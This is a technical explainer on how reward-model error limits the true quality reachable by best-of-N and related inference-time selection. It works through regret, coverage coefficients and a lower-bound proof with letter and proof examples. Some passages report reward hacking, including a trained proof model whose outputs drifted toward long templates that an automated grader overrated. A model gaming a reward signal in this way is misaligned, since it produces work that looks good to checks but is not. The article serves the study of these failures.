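# How an Imperfect Reward Model Limits the True Reward Reachable at Inference Time

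## Choosing a response with an estimated reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run draws one response according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same maths problem may yield a valid proof and an invalid one. A developer with spare computing power can use this variation by drawing several responses, scoring each, and returning the one with the best score. This selection happens at inference time, when a finished model answers prompts, and doesn't change the model.

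The score usually comes from a learned model, because the quality that the developer cares about cannot yet be measured when the response is chosen. For example, nobody has checked the proof, or the user has not read the reply. A learned score contains errors, which limit how good the chosen response can be. The theory of inference-time selection is about how much true quality the best possible selection method can guarantee when the score is accurate to within a known average error.

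### A system for programming contests

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind from ByteDance's AI laboratory, Seed. The system starts 16 independent threads for each contest problem. In each thread, a model writes a program and then judges it several times, each time reasoning through the code and ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect. If every verdict is positive, the thread stops. Otherwise the model rewrites the program using one of the negative verdicts and judges the new version, for up to 16 rounds. When all the threads have finished, the system submits the program with the most positive verdicts from any thread or round.

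A submitted program succeeds only if it passes every test that a judge runs on it. The selection step has no access to those tests, so it relies on the model's verdicts about which programs are correct. After a training stage devoted to verification, about 89 percent of those verdicts were right, but roughly one in nine of the programs the model judged correct was wrong.

The method still performed well on 456 hard problems. Its single submitted program was correct about as often as at least one of 16 separate attempts by the underlying model, and it used an average of 7.6 million tokens (word fragments) per problem. Both rewriting and selection contributed to this result, so it does not show how well selection works alone.

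### The terms of the problem

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) formalizes the problem of selecting a response using an imperfect score. Two example prompts will illustrate its terms. The first asks for a proof that the sum of two odd squares is never a square. In the second, a chat user asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler.

The *base policy*, π_ref, is the language model that generates the candidate responses. For a prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model generates the response y. Its responses to the maths prompt are attempted proofs, some valid and some not, and its responses to the chat prompt are letters that differ in tact, length and accuracy.

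The *true reward*, r*(x, y), measures the quality that the designer wants in a response, on a scale from 0 to some maximum. For the proof, it can be 1 if the argument is valid and 0 otherwise. For the letter, it might be a grade between 0 and 1 for how well the letter serves the tenant, though perhaps nobody will ever write that grade down.

The *reward model*, r̂(x, y), is a learned function that estimates the true reward, and the designer can compute it for any sampled response. It could be a verifier that scores an attempted proof 0.93, or a model fitted to people's preferences between letters. Huang and colleagues don't restrict where it comes from, so the designer may have trained it, downloaded it, or derived it from the base policy, as ByteDance did when it used one model to both write and judge.

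Much work on selection needs no separate symbol for the true reward. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026), for example, defines a reward model as a function that gives higher values to preferable responses. This definition is reasonable when the goal is to reach a given score efficiently, but it rules out the problem that concerns Huang and colleagues, that a worse response can receive a higher score. They therefore distinguish the estimated reward r̂ from the true reward r*.

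Huang and colleagues measure a selection method against a *comparator policy*, π*, which is a reference distribution over good responses. They begin from the aim of finding the best response that exists, but a selection method can only return a response that the base policy has sampled, and the best proof may be one that the base policy would not write in a billion attempts. For the maths prompt, π* might instead put all its probability on valid proofs of the sort that the base policy sometimes writes. How demanding a comparator is depends on how often the base policy produces the comparator's responses, a property called coverage. The comparator is used only in the analysis, and the selection method has no access to it.

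*Regret* is the comparator's expected true reward minus that of the selection method. Write J(π; x) for the average true reward of responses drawn from a policy π, and π̂ for the distribution of responses that the method returns. Then

J(π; x) = E_{y ∼ π(· | x)} [ r*(x, y) ]

regret = J(π*; x) − J(π̂; x)

If the comparator always gives a valid proof and the method returns one 80 percent of the time, the regret is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the comparator's letters have an average reward of 0.9 and the method's letters average 0.7, the regret is also 0.2. Regret is negative when a method outperforms a weak comparator.

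The simplest selection method is *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N independent responses y₁, …, y_N from the base policy π_ref(· | x) and returns the one with the highest reward model score r̂(x, yᵢ).

*Reward hacking* occurs when stronger optimization raises the reward model's score while the true reward falls. In best-of-N sampling, optimization gets stronger as N increases. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger N can make it easier to find outputs that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

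Optimization during training can open the same gap between score and quality. *MaxProof*, an account of how the Chinese developer MiniMax trained a model to write mathematical proofs, includes figures from an earlier attempt that relied on a single, fairly simple automated grader. MiniMax later compared that grader's scores with those of an independent scorer. As training went on, the share of proofs that the grader scored at least 0.7 and the independent scorer scored at most 0.3 rose from about 2.9 percent to 8.0 percent. The proofs also grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000 and settled into a template of numbered steps and "Verification" sections. These figures show that a growing share of proofs was overrated, but they don't include the average quality of all the proofs, which would have to fall for the case to meet the strict definition.

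### Measuring the reward model's error

No guarantee about the true reward is possible if the reward model can be wrong without limit. Huang and colleagues measure its quality by the *mean-squared error*, the average squared gap between estimated and true reward over responses drawn from the base policy:

ε² = E_{y ∼ π_ref(· | x)} [ (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² ]

The square root of the average squared error, ε, is on the same scale as the reward. Squaring treats overrating and underrating alike and weights large errors more than proportionally. The average is specific to one prompt. A reward model with a small error across thousands of prompts may still have a large ε on an unusual one, and the response a user gets depends on the ε for their prompt.

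The average in ε² is over the base policy's responses because the base policy supplies every candidate that the reward model will have to score. Developers also commonly fit reward models to these responses, which directly reduces this average. An average over all possible texts would consist almost entirely of gibberish that no one will ever score. An average over the comparator's responses would show how far to trust the scores of good responses, but nobody can draw from the comparator. An average over the responses that a method returns would differ from method to method, so it could not serve as a common starting point for comparing them. The limitation of using the base policy is that ε² describes a response picked at random, while methods use the scores to choose which response to return.

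To illustrate the difference, suppose the base policy only ever writes one of four letters to the landlord. Letter A is bland. Letter B is sound but sets no deadline. Letter C is complete and firm. Letter D is long and polished but relies on a law that does not exist.

| Letter | Probability under π_ref | True reward r* | Score r̂ | Squared error | Probability × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
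| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.036 |

The last column sums to ε² = 0.04, so ε = 0.2. The reward model's estimates are exact for two letters and nearly exact for a third letter. 90% of its mean-squared error comes from letter D, which the base policy writes one time in ten.

Now let best-of-N sampling draw four letters, possibly with repeats. It returns D whenever D is among them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. It returns C about 42 percent of the time, B 21 percent and A 3 percent. Best-of-4 uses four times the computation of a single random draw and raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.81, but the average true reward is 0.599, compared with 0.600 for the single draw. Against a comparator that always sends letter C, which has a true reward of 0.8, the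 regret is 0.201 for best-of-4 and 0.200 for a single draw.

The mean-squared error alone does not determine this outcome. A reward model that overrated all four letters by exactly 0.2 would also have ε² = 0.04, but it would rank them perfectly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not be the tightest one, so bounds based on it may be conservative. They use it because it is arguably the most common way to formalize the mismatch between a reward model and the true reward.

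### What the designer can see

A claim about every possible selection method has to specify what a method may do. Huang and colleagues use what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. For a given prompt, the designer may draw N responses from the base policy and learn each one's likelihood, π_ref(yᵢ | x), and score, r̂(x, yᵢ). The designer has no other access to the two models, and so cannot inspect their weights (the internal numbers set by training) or work backwards from the reward model to a text with an extreme score. After the N draws, the method may do any calculation with the responses, likelihoods and scores. Best-of-N sampling fits the framework but ignores the likelihoods and uses only the order of the scores.

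The framework measures computation by the number of draws, N. This is a deliberate simplification, like counting the comparisons a sorting procedure makes instead of timing it on a particular machine. It leaves out practical matters such as running time, which are important to anyone running a service. Jacobson and colleagues point out that the time needed to generate a batch of responses depends on how busy the server is and how long the responses are, so the same N may take different amounts of time. The framework also does not directly describe a system that rewrites its drafts, because a rewritten program depends on the attempt before it. One could count each of ByteDance's threads as a single draw that takes a lot of computation, but the likelihood of its final program would then be hard to compute.

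Within this framework the true reward is *unobserved*, meaning that no query returns r*(x, y) for any response, even with noise added. The draws and likelihoods come from π_ref, and the scores come from r̂. If those two functions are fixed, changing the true reward does not change the probability of anything the designer sees.

This restricts only what the selection method receives, so someone else may still know the truth. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports a score of 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, after sampling the equivalent of 256 answers per question and choosing among them with a learned scoring model. The scoring model chose without the answer key, which the experimenters needed to compute the 84.8 percent.

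Real systems sometimes relax the restriction. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it described a procedure for software repair tasks that sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the tests visible in the code repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. The success rate on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 77.2 to 82.0 percent. The procedure did not use the hidden tests that decide success, but the visible tests gave it a small direct check on whether the code worked, which a learned score can only estimate.

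In the strict version of the problem, the designer can learn about the true reward r* only by combining the reward model's scores with a promise that their mean-squared error is at most ε². In the example of the four letters, the designer can learn the probabilities and the scores, and is promised that ε² is no more than 0.04. If the scores of A, B and C are exact, the score of D can be off by up to about 0.63, because 0.1 × 0.63² is roughly 0.04. The true reward of D could then be anything from about 0.27 to the maximum of 1. D may therefore be the worst of the four letters or the best, and a guarantee has to hold in both cases.

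Huang and colleagues separate two questions about this problem. The regret question is how close a method can come to the comparator, given ε², with unlimited draws. The computational question is how many draws it takes to get that close. Jacobson and colleagues study a practical problem related to the computational question: when another batch of samples is worth the extra computation and delay. They measure the benefit by the reward model's score, which keeps improving with extra samples, but with diminishing returns. The regret question is different because extra draws supply only more likelihoods and scores. A designer who drew a million letters would know all four probabilities almost exactly, but still wouldn't know whether letter D deserves its score of 0.9.

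## How a small average error grows on the selected responses

A reward model with a small mean-squared error may be much less accurate on the responses a method selects. In the example of the four letters, the average gap between score and true reward is 0.10 for a random letter and 0.21 for a letter chosen by best-of-4, which favours the overrated letter D. The limit on this growth in error depends on how far the method's choices depart from the base policy.

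### Accurate on typical responses, wrong at the top

Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that reward models learn from typical outputs, while selection favours responses with unusually high scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate the strength of this preference in *Whether or Where?*. When N is 64, best-of-N returns a response scoring in the top 1 percent about half the time, because the probability that 64 draws include at least one such response is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47 percent. Suppose that a reward model is reliable except in this top 1 percent, where it gives high scores to worthless responses. This fault affects only one random response in 100, so it would barely lower the model's average accuracy, but it makes nearly half of the responses that best-of-64 returns worthless.

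A reward model can also fail on the highest-scoring responses without an isolated fault of this kind. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that wrong answers can get the highest scores even if right answers score higher on average, when the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. For example, suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A random right answer outscores a random wrong one 71 percent of the time. But a wrong answer is nearly three times as likely as a right one to score above 4, and more than 13 times as likely to score above 5.

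Tests of real reward models suggest that such failures are uncommon. Gui and colleagues found few failures, all in code generation, in public collections of 32 responses per prompt, though 32 responses are too few to reveal a fault that affects one response in a thousand. They also caused a failure deliberately by withholding the questions from a reward model that scored 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The top-scoring 1 percent of answers were right 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer, compared with 5.4 points more often when the model was given the questions too.

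### The coverage coefficient

To limit the error on selected responses, one first needs a measure of how far a policy π departs from the base policy. The starting point is the likelihood ratio,

w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

which is 10 if π returns a response ten times as often as the base policy does, and 0 if π never returns it. The *coverage coefficient* is the average of this ratio over the responses that π returns:

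C(π) = E_{y ∼ π(· | x)} [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Huang and colleagues define the coefficient for the comparator, and C without an argument means the comparator's value, but the formula works for any policy. A low value means good coverage. The base policy has the minimum value, 1. A policy that always returns letter D has a coefficient of 1/0.1 = 10, and best-of-4 on the same letters has one of about 2.2. If a policy ever returns something that the base policy cannot write, its coefficient is infinite.

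An average over π is the same as an average over the base policy in which each response has weight w(y). The coefficient can therefore also be written as a mean square:

C(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · w(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · w(y)² = E_{π_ref} [ w(y)² ]

Under the base policy the ratio w has a mean of 1, so its variance is C(π) − 1. This variance is the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

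χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{π_ref} [ (w(y) − 1)² ] = C(π) − 1

Sriraman and Block use this definition. Huang and colleagues multiply it by ½, so their divergence is (C(π) − 1)/2. The policy that always returns letter D has a χ² divergence of 9 by the first convention and 4.5 by the second.

### The error under any policy

Let Δ(y) = |r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y)| be the size of the reward model's error on response y. The average of Δ² over responses from the base policy is ε². We want to bound the average of Δ over responses from another policy π, which takes three steps.

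First, rewrite the average over π as a weighted average over the base policy:

E_π [ Δ(y) ] = E_{π_ref} [ w(y) · Δ(y) ]

Second, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

E_{π_ref} [ w(y) · Δ(y) ] ≤ √( E_{π_ref} [ w(y)² ] ) · √( E_{π_ref} [ Δ(y)² ] )

Third, substitute. The mean square of w is C(π), and the mean square of Δ is ε², so

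E_π [ |r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y)| ] ≤ √( C(π) · ε² )

The error therefore grows no faster than the square root of the coverage coefficient. For a reward model with ε = 0.05 and rewards from 0 to 1, the limits are as follows.

| Coverage coefficient C(π) | Largest possible average error √(C(π)·ε²) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the limit is as wide as the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. The error can be this large. Suppose that one in 400 responses from the base policy is worthless but gets a perfect score from the reward model, which scores every other response exactly. The mean-squared error is 1/400 = 0.0025, so ε is 0.05. A policy that returns only the worthless responses has a coverage coefficient of 400 and an average error of 1.

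The two sides of the inequality are equal when the size of the error is proportional to the likelihood ratio, with Δ(y) = (ε/√C(π)) · w(y) for every response the base policy can generate. The reward model is then exact on responses that π never returns, and its error on a response that π makes ten times more likely is ten times its error on a response whose probability π leaves unchanged. Huang and colleagues use similar errors, proportional to the difference between two policies' likelihood ratios, to prove that no selection method can avoid a regret of this order.

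Real errors need not have this shape. For the policy that always returns letter D, the inequality allows an average error of 0.63, and the actual error is 0.60. For best-of-4, it allows 0.30, and the actual error is 0.21. For a policy that always returns letter B, it allows 0.37, and the actual error is zero. A designer who knows only ε cannot tell these cases apart, so a guarantee has to cover the worst of them.

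The same limit applies to the difference between a policy's average score and its average true reward, because positive and negative errors partly cancel when averaged, which can only make the difference smaller. If ε is 0.05 and a policy with a coverage coefficient of 25 has an average score of 0.9, its average true reward is at least 0.65. Regret involves two such differences, because the reward model may score the method's responses too high and may also score the comparator's responses too low, so that the method doesn't select them. A designer can limit the first problem by choosing a method that stays close to the base policy. Best-of-N, for example, never makes a response more than N times as likely as it is under the base policy. The second problem depends on the comparator's coefficient, C, which the choice of method does not affect.

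According to Sriraman and Block, the χ² divergence appears in this theory only because the reward model's error is measured by its mean square, which Cauchy–Schwarz pairs with a mean-square likelihood ratio. They see no other reason to prefer this measure of coverage, and they use a different one when they measure the error differently.

### Average and uniform coverage

The coverage coefficient is an average, so a few extreme ratios may have little effect on it. The *uniform coverage coefficient*, C∞, is the largest ratio:

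C∞ = max_y π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

C can never exceed C∞, because an average cannot exceed the maximum (or, with infinitely many responses, the supremum, which is the least upper bound). An example from the proofs of Huang and colleagues shows that C can be far smaller. The possible responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the base policy writes response i with probability 3/4^i. The comparator gives response i the probability 2^(−i) up to i = 10, and 2^10 · π_ref(i) beyond that. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

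| Response i | Base policy π_ref(i) | Comparator π*(i) | Ratio | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0.0029 | 0.031 | 10.7 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.0000029 | 0.00098 | 341 | 1/3 |
| 11 and above, together | 0.00000095 | 0.00098 | 1,024 | 1 |

Each response's contribution to C is its ratio multiplied by its probability under the comparator. Over the first ten responses, the ratio doubles at each step and the comparator's probability halves, so each contributes 1/3. The remaining responses contribute 1 in total, so C is 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3, while C∞ is 1,024. (The constants in the paper's proof are smaller, about 3.7 and 341, but this does not affect the argument.) If the formula changed at i = 20 instead of i = 10, C would rise to only about 7.7, while C∞ would exceed a million.

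The choice of coefficient greatly affects the guarantee. With ε = 0.05, the error limit for this comparator is √(4.33 × 0.0025), or about 0.10. Replacing C with C∞ would give 1.6, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

Up to i = 10, the comparator in this example is an *exponential tilt* of the base policy, which means it multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with i. Huang and colleagues argue that this resembles language modelling, because a language model computes its probabilities by exponentiating internal scores and normalizing them. They expect C∞ to be much larger than C in general. Sriraman and Block also doubt that the ratios have a reasonable upper limit for long responses, unless rewards are simply right or wrong. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a comparator that makes each token 1.1 times more likely makes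 a 200-token response about 190 million times more likely. Long responses can raise C as well, but an extreme ratio affects C only in proportion to how often the comparator gives that response.

### When answers are right or wrong

The two coefficients coincide in one important case. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the base policy is right with probability p. Let the comparator be the base policy restricted to right answers. It never gives a wrong answer, and it gives each right one with probability

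π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / p

The ratio is 1/p for every right answer, so its average C and its maximum C∞ both equal 1/p. If the base policy solves a problem 4 percent of the time, both coefficients are 25, and a reward model with ε = 0.05 may have an average error of 0.25 on the right answers.

Huang and colleagues loosely describe this comparator as uniform over the correct answers, but the equality holds only if it keeps the base policy's proportions among them. Suppose the base policy writes one valid proof with probability 0.19 and another with probability 0.01, so that p = 0.2. The restricted base policy gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and both coefficients are 5. A comparator that gave each proof half the time would be right just as often, but its C would be about 26 and its C∞ would be 50. No comparator that is always right can have C below 1/p, which also follows from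 the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

### Coverage in a language model

A language model has good coverage when it gives a reasonable share of its probability to good responses. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has much better coverage on that problem than one that solves it once in 20,000, though a user who sees one answer from each will probably see two failures. Coverage also varies by prompt, so the same model may have good coverage on routine letters and poor coverage on unusual proofs.

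*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies where coverage comes from. It uses a related measure, the probability that a response from a reference distribution has a likelihood ratio of at least N. In the tilted example above, the comparator's ratio is at least 100 only about 0.4 percent of the time. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, average fit to the training data kept improving as the model trained, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted better than average fit whether N attempts would include a right answer.

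In that work, sampling succeeds if any response is correct, so coverage determines only whether the model produces a correct one. With an imperfect reward model, coverage also determines how large the reward model's errors on good answers can be. The rarer those answers are under the base policy, the less the errors on them add to ε², so the larger those errors can be.

A designer usually cannot calculate C for a given prompt. The denominator of the ratio is the likelihood of a response under the base policy, which is available for each sampled response, but the numerator depends on a comparator that nobody can query. Chen and colleagues say their measure also cannot be estimated in general, because it depends on an unknown distribution. They note an exception for a model that learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

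When answers are right or wrong, C is 1/p for the restricted comparator, but estimating p requires someone to check which answers are right. A benchmark with an answer key makes this possible, though it can take many samples. If p is 1/400, there is a 78 percent chance that 100 attempts include no right answer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) used 10,000 attempts per problem as its ground truth. Even an unbiased estimate of p can give a biased estimate of a quantity calculated from it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this for 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The problem is worse for 1/p. If p is 0.01, so that C is 100, a developer who checks 100 answers and finds two right ones will estimate C as 50. There is also a 37 percent chance of finding none, which gives no finite estimate.

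## Why more computation does not remove the barrier

For any selection method, there are cases in which the regret is of order √(C·ε²), however many responses the method draws. This result is stronger than the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which only limits how wrong a reward model can be about the responses that a policy returns. The inequality alone does not rule out a method that uses extra samples to identify unreliable scores and avoid the errors they cause.

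### Two groups with the same score

The two-group example shows why. A user again asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. In group A letters, the tenant writes that they will withhold rent until the landlord repairs the boiler, and in group B letters, that they will pay for the repair and deduct the cost from the rent. Local law allows only withholding rent in world A and only deducting the cost in world B. The base policy writes a letter from each group with probability 1/C, and the reward model gives every letter a score of 0.5.

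| Letters | Probability under π_ref | Score r̂ | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1/C | 0.5 | 0.5 + δ | 0.5 − δ |
| Group B | 1/C | 0.5 | 0.5 − δ | 0.5 + δ |
| All others | 1 − 2/C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The comparator is the base policy restricted to the lawful group. This restriction makes each lawful letter C times as likely as before, so the coverage coefficient is C in both worlds. Each group adds δ²/C to the mean-squared error, and the other letters add nothing:

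ε² = δ²/C + δ²/C = 2δ²/C, so δ = √(C·ε²/2)

If C is 100 and ε is 0.05, δ is about 0.354. The lawful letters are worth 0.854 and the unlawful ones 0.146, even though the reward model is exactly right about 98 percent of the base policy's outputs.

Now take any selection method, and let a and b be the probabilities that it returns a letter from group A and from group B. The samples, likelihoods and scores follow the same distribution in both worlds, so a and b are also the same in both. The method's average true reward is 0.5 + δ(a − b) in world A and 0.5 − δ(a − b) in world B, while the comparator's is always 0.5 + δ. The regrets are therefore

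world A: δ(1 − a + b)

world B: δ(1 + a − b)

They add up to 2δ, so at least one of them is δ or more.

The number of samples does not appear in this calculation, because extra letters look the same in both worlds. A method that always picks group A has no regret in world A and a regret of 0.707 in world B. Returning a single random letter gives a regret of 0.354 in either world, and no method can guarantee less.

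More groups make the loss larger. Suppose the base policy's letters fall into 100 equally likely groups, and the reward model scores them all 0.5. One unknown group has a true reward of 1, and the other 99 have a true reward of 0.5. The mean-squared error is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, so ε is still 0.05, and a comparator that returns only the best group still has a coefficient of 100. The method's probabilities for the 100 groups add up to 1, so it must return at least one group no more than 1 percent of the time. If that is the good group, the method's average true reward is at most 0.505. The regret is at least 0.495, which is almost √(C·ε²) = 0.5.

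### The general bound

Huang and colleagues state a general lower bound as Proposition 2.3 of their paper. The order of its parts matters:

1. Fix a prompt x, a base policy π_ref and an error level ε.
2. Take any selection algorithm, and any number C from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient that any policy has under this base policy.
3. Then there exist a reward model r̂, a true reward r* and a comparator π* such that the mean-squared error is at most ε², the comparator's coverage coefficient is at most C, and

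J(π*; x) − J(π̂; x) ≥ ¼ · √(C·ε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.125. This is smaller than the 0.354 of the two-group example, but the proposition also applies when the responses do not fall into such groups.

The coefficient is largest for the policy that always returns the base policy's rarest response, where it equals 1 divided by that response's probability. In the earlier example of four letters, the rarest letter has a probability of 0.1, so the maximum is 10 and the proposition does not apply. For a language model that writes long responses, the maximum is extremely large.

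The true reward is chosen after the algorithm, so each algorithm may have its own hard case, and the proposition does not show that any single prompt defeats every method. Always picking group A is perfect in world A but does badly in world B, and nothing in the samples distinguishes the two worlds. The proposition therefore limits what a designer who knows only ε and C can guarantee. It does not predict the regret on a particular prompt, which may be zero if the reward model happens to rank the best responses correctly.

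*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies selection methods that protect the privacy of the reward model's training data. It uses the proposition, which it calls the "regret skyline", as a benchmark for these methods. It describes the bound as tight because an algorithm by Huang and colleagues that discounts high scores on rare responses achieves regret of the same order.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs a true reward that is bad for whatever the algorithm does. Write w*(y) for the comparator's likelihood ratio and ŵ(y) for the same ratio for the algorithm's output distribution π̂. The distance between the two policies is

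D = √( E_{π_ref} [ (w*(y) − ŵ(y))² ] )

The main tool is a perturbation lemma, which turns the reward model's scores into a true reward:

r*(x, y) = r̂(x, y) + ε · (w*(y) − ŵ(y)) / D

The true reward is above the score for responses that the comparator returns more often than the algorithm does, and below it for responses that the algorithm returns more often. Dividing by D makes the mean-squared error exactly ε². The change in reward also widens the comparator's lead over the algorithm by

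Σ_y (π*(y | x) − π̂(y | x)) · (r*(x, y) − r̂(x, y)) = (ε/D) · D² = ε·D

Next, the proof sets every score to 0, which makes the reward model uninformative. All policies then have the same average score, so the regret is ε·D. The algorithm has no access to the true reward, so π̂ is the same for every comparator. For the regret to be small, π̂ would have to be close to every possible comparator at once, but the proof uses two that are far apart.

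If the algorithm moves far from the base policy, it can do worse than the base policy. In the proof, π̂ is far away when its coverage coefficient, C(π̂), is above C/8. With the base policy as comparator, D² = C(π̂) − 1, which is at least C/16 because C is at least 16. The regret is then at least ¼√(C·ε²). An algorithm that concentrates on a few responses without useful scores may concentrate on bad ones and give the user a worse result than a random draw from the base policy.

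If the algorithm stays close to the base policy, so that C(π̂) is at most C/8, it can lose to a more ambitious comparator. The proof mixes the base policy with the policy that always returns the rarest response, in proportions that give the mixture a coefficient between C/2 and C. Expanding the square in D² and bounding the cross term gives

D² ≥ ½·C(π*) − C(π̂) ≥ C/4 − C/8 = C/8

The regret is then at least √(C·ε²/8), or about 0.35·√(C·ε²). This case includes best-of-N sampling for every N if it breaks ties at random, because it returns a random draw when the scores are equal.

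The same conclusion follows more directly from the triangle inequality, which D satisfies. A comparator with coefficient C is √(C − 1) away from the base policy, so every algorithm must be at least half that distance from one of the two. Its regret against one of them is therefore at least ½·ε·√(C − 1). With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.249, about twice the bound in the proposition.

### True rewards outside the assumed range

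The setting assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, but the perturbation lemma allows any real number, and the proof always violates the assumption. The likelihood ratios w* and ŵ both average 1 under the base policy, so their difference averages 0. With every score set to 0, some true rewards must therefore be negative.

The larger problem is that the true reward of a rare response can be enormous, and setting the scores to 0.5 instead would not fix this. Suppose C is 100, ε is 0.05, the rarest response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the algorithm returns a single random draw. The proof's mixed comparator returns the rarest response about 7 times in 10 billion. To give this comparator an advantage of 0.354, the construction gives that response a true reward of about 500 million, which is far more than any letter to a landlord could merit.

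The bound can be false if true rewards must stay between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a base policy has only two possible responses, one of which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A comparator with a coefficient of at most 100 can return the rare response only about once in a billion attempts, so it can outperform a single random draw by at most about a billionth. The proposition would require a regret of 0.125.

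The two-group example avoids this problem. Its true rewards stay between 0 and 1 whenever δ is at most 0.5, meaning C·ε² is at most 0.5. If C·ε² is larger, setting δ to 0.5 still gives a regret of at least half the reward scale. The example requires two separate groups of responses, each with a base probability of about 1/C. Such groups usually exist for a language model because it spreads its probability over a huge number of long responses, though a prompt with a one-word answer may be an exception. The barrier therefore still holds with bounded rewards for the base policies that matter most in practice, but the proposition's proof does not establish this.

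### Errors without an adversary

The proof uses a true reward chosen to defeat a particular algorithm. The errors in real reward models come from limited data and imperfect training, not from an attempt to exploit a selection method, so one might expect the limit to be less severe in practice.

More computation makes no difference in the two-group example because the loss comes from the designer not knowing which group is better. If a fair coin, independent of the method, decides which world is real, every method has an average regret of exactly δ, because its regrets in the two worlds add up to 2δ. Likewise, if chance decides which of the 100 groups is the good one, every method has an average regret of 0.495.

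The barrier also remains when the reward model is useful. Suppose that the letters outside groups A and B are worth 0.2, and that the reward model scores them correctly. A designer who follows the scores will return letters from groups A and B, which raises the average true reward from about 0.21 to 0.5 if the method picks both groups equally often. But the scores don't help the designer choose between A and B. The comparator still averages 0.854, and every method still has a regret of at least 0.354 in one of the two worlds.

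Where the errors fall does make a difference. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds use reward functions that differ only on a small set of responses, which the base policy rarely produces. An ε of 0.05 could instead come from errors of at most 0.05 on every response. The highest-scoring response in a batch would then have a true reward at most 0.1 below that of the best response in the batch.

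In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used four reward models to score answers by a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With the best of the four, ARMO-RM, the highest-scoring right answer scored above every wrong answer, so best-of-N sampling would always find a right answer to that problem with enough samples. They comment that their assumptions may sometimes be "too pessimistic". One problem cannot show how common such cases are, but it does show that a real reward model can make errors that do not stop best-of-N from selecting a right answer.

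### What further queries can reveal

Drawing more samples cannot distinguish the two worlds. Scoring the same letter again provides no new information either, because the reward model returns the same score.

Some reward models give scores that vary randomly between queries, however, and averaging repeated queries to them helps up to a point. ByteDance's contest system, for example, has a model judge each program several times. Suppose a program is wrong, so its true reward is 0, but the model judges it correct 70 percent of the time. A single verdict, counted as 0 or 1, has an average squared error of 0.7. The average of 100 verdicts has an expected squared error of about 0.492, and no number of verdicts can bring it below 0.49. Averaging removes the random part of the error but not the model's consistent tendency to accept this program. The ε in the barrier can then refer to the averaged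 score instead of a single verdict.

An algorithm could also use extra computation to examine the responses, for example by checking each letter against a database of laws. The lower bound still applies, because the true reward may be any function with the right mean-squared error, including one under which the database is wrong. In practice, a designer may have good reason to trust the database and can then rule out one of the two worlds. The computation is valuable in that case only because the designer has information about the true reward beyond r̂ and ε.

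A separate problem is that a small batch may contain no good response, and more samples do help with that. Huang and colleagues prove that if N is below roughly 1/ε, there are cases with good coverage in which every algorithm has regret of order 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. This loss shrinks as N grows, unlike the loss in the two-group example.

### Beam search

Many systems score unfinished responses and drop the low-scoring ones early, which saves the computation needed to complete them. *Beam search*, a common method of this kind, keeps a fixed number of partial responses, called the beam. At each step, it extends each one by a token and keeps the highest-scoring extensions for the next step.

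The two-group argument also applies to beam search, although beam search falls outside the sample-and-evaluate framework because it chooses which partial responses to continue. If it scores partial responses using only π_ref and r̂, the scores are the same in worlds A and B, so the search returns each response with the same probability in both. This holds even with full access to the weights of both models.

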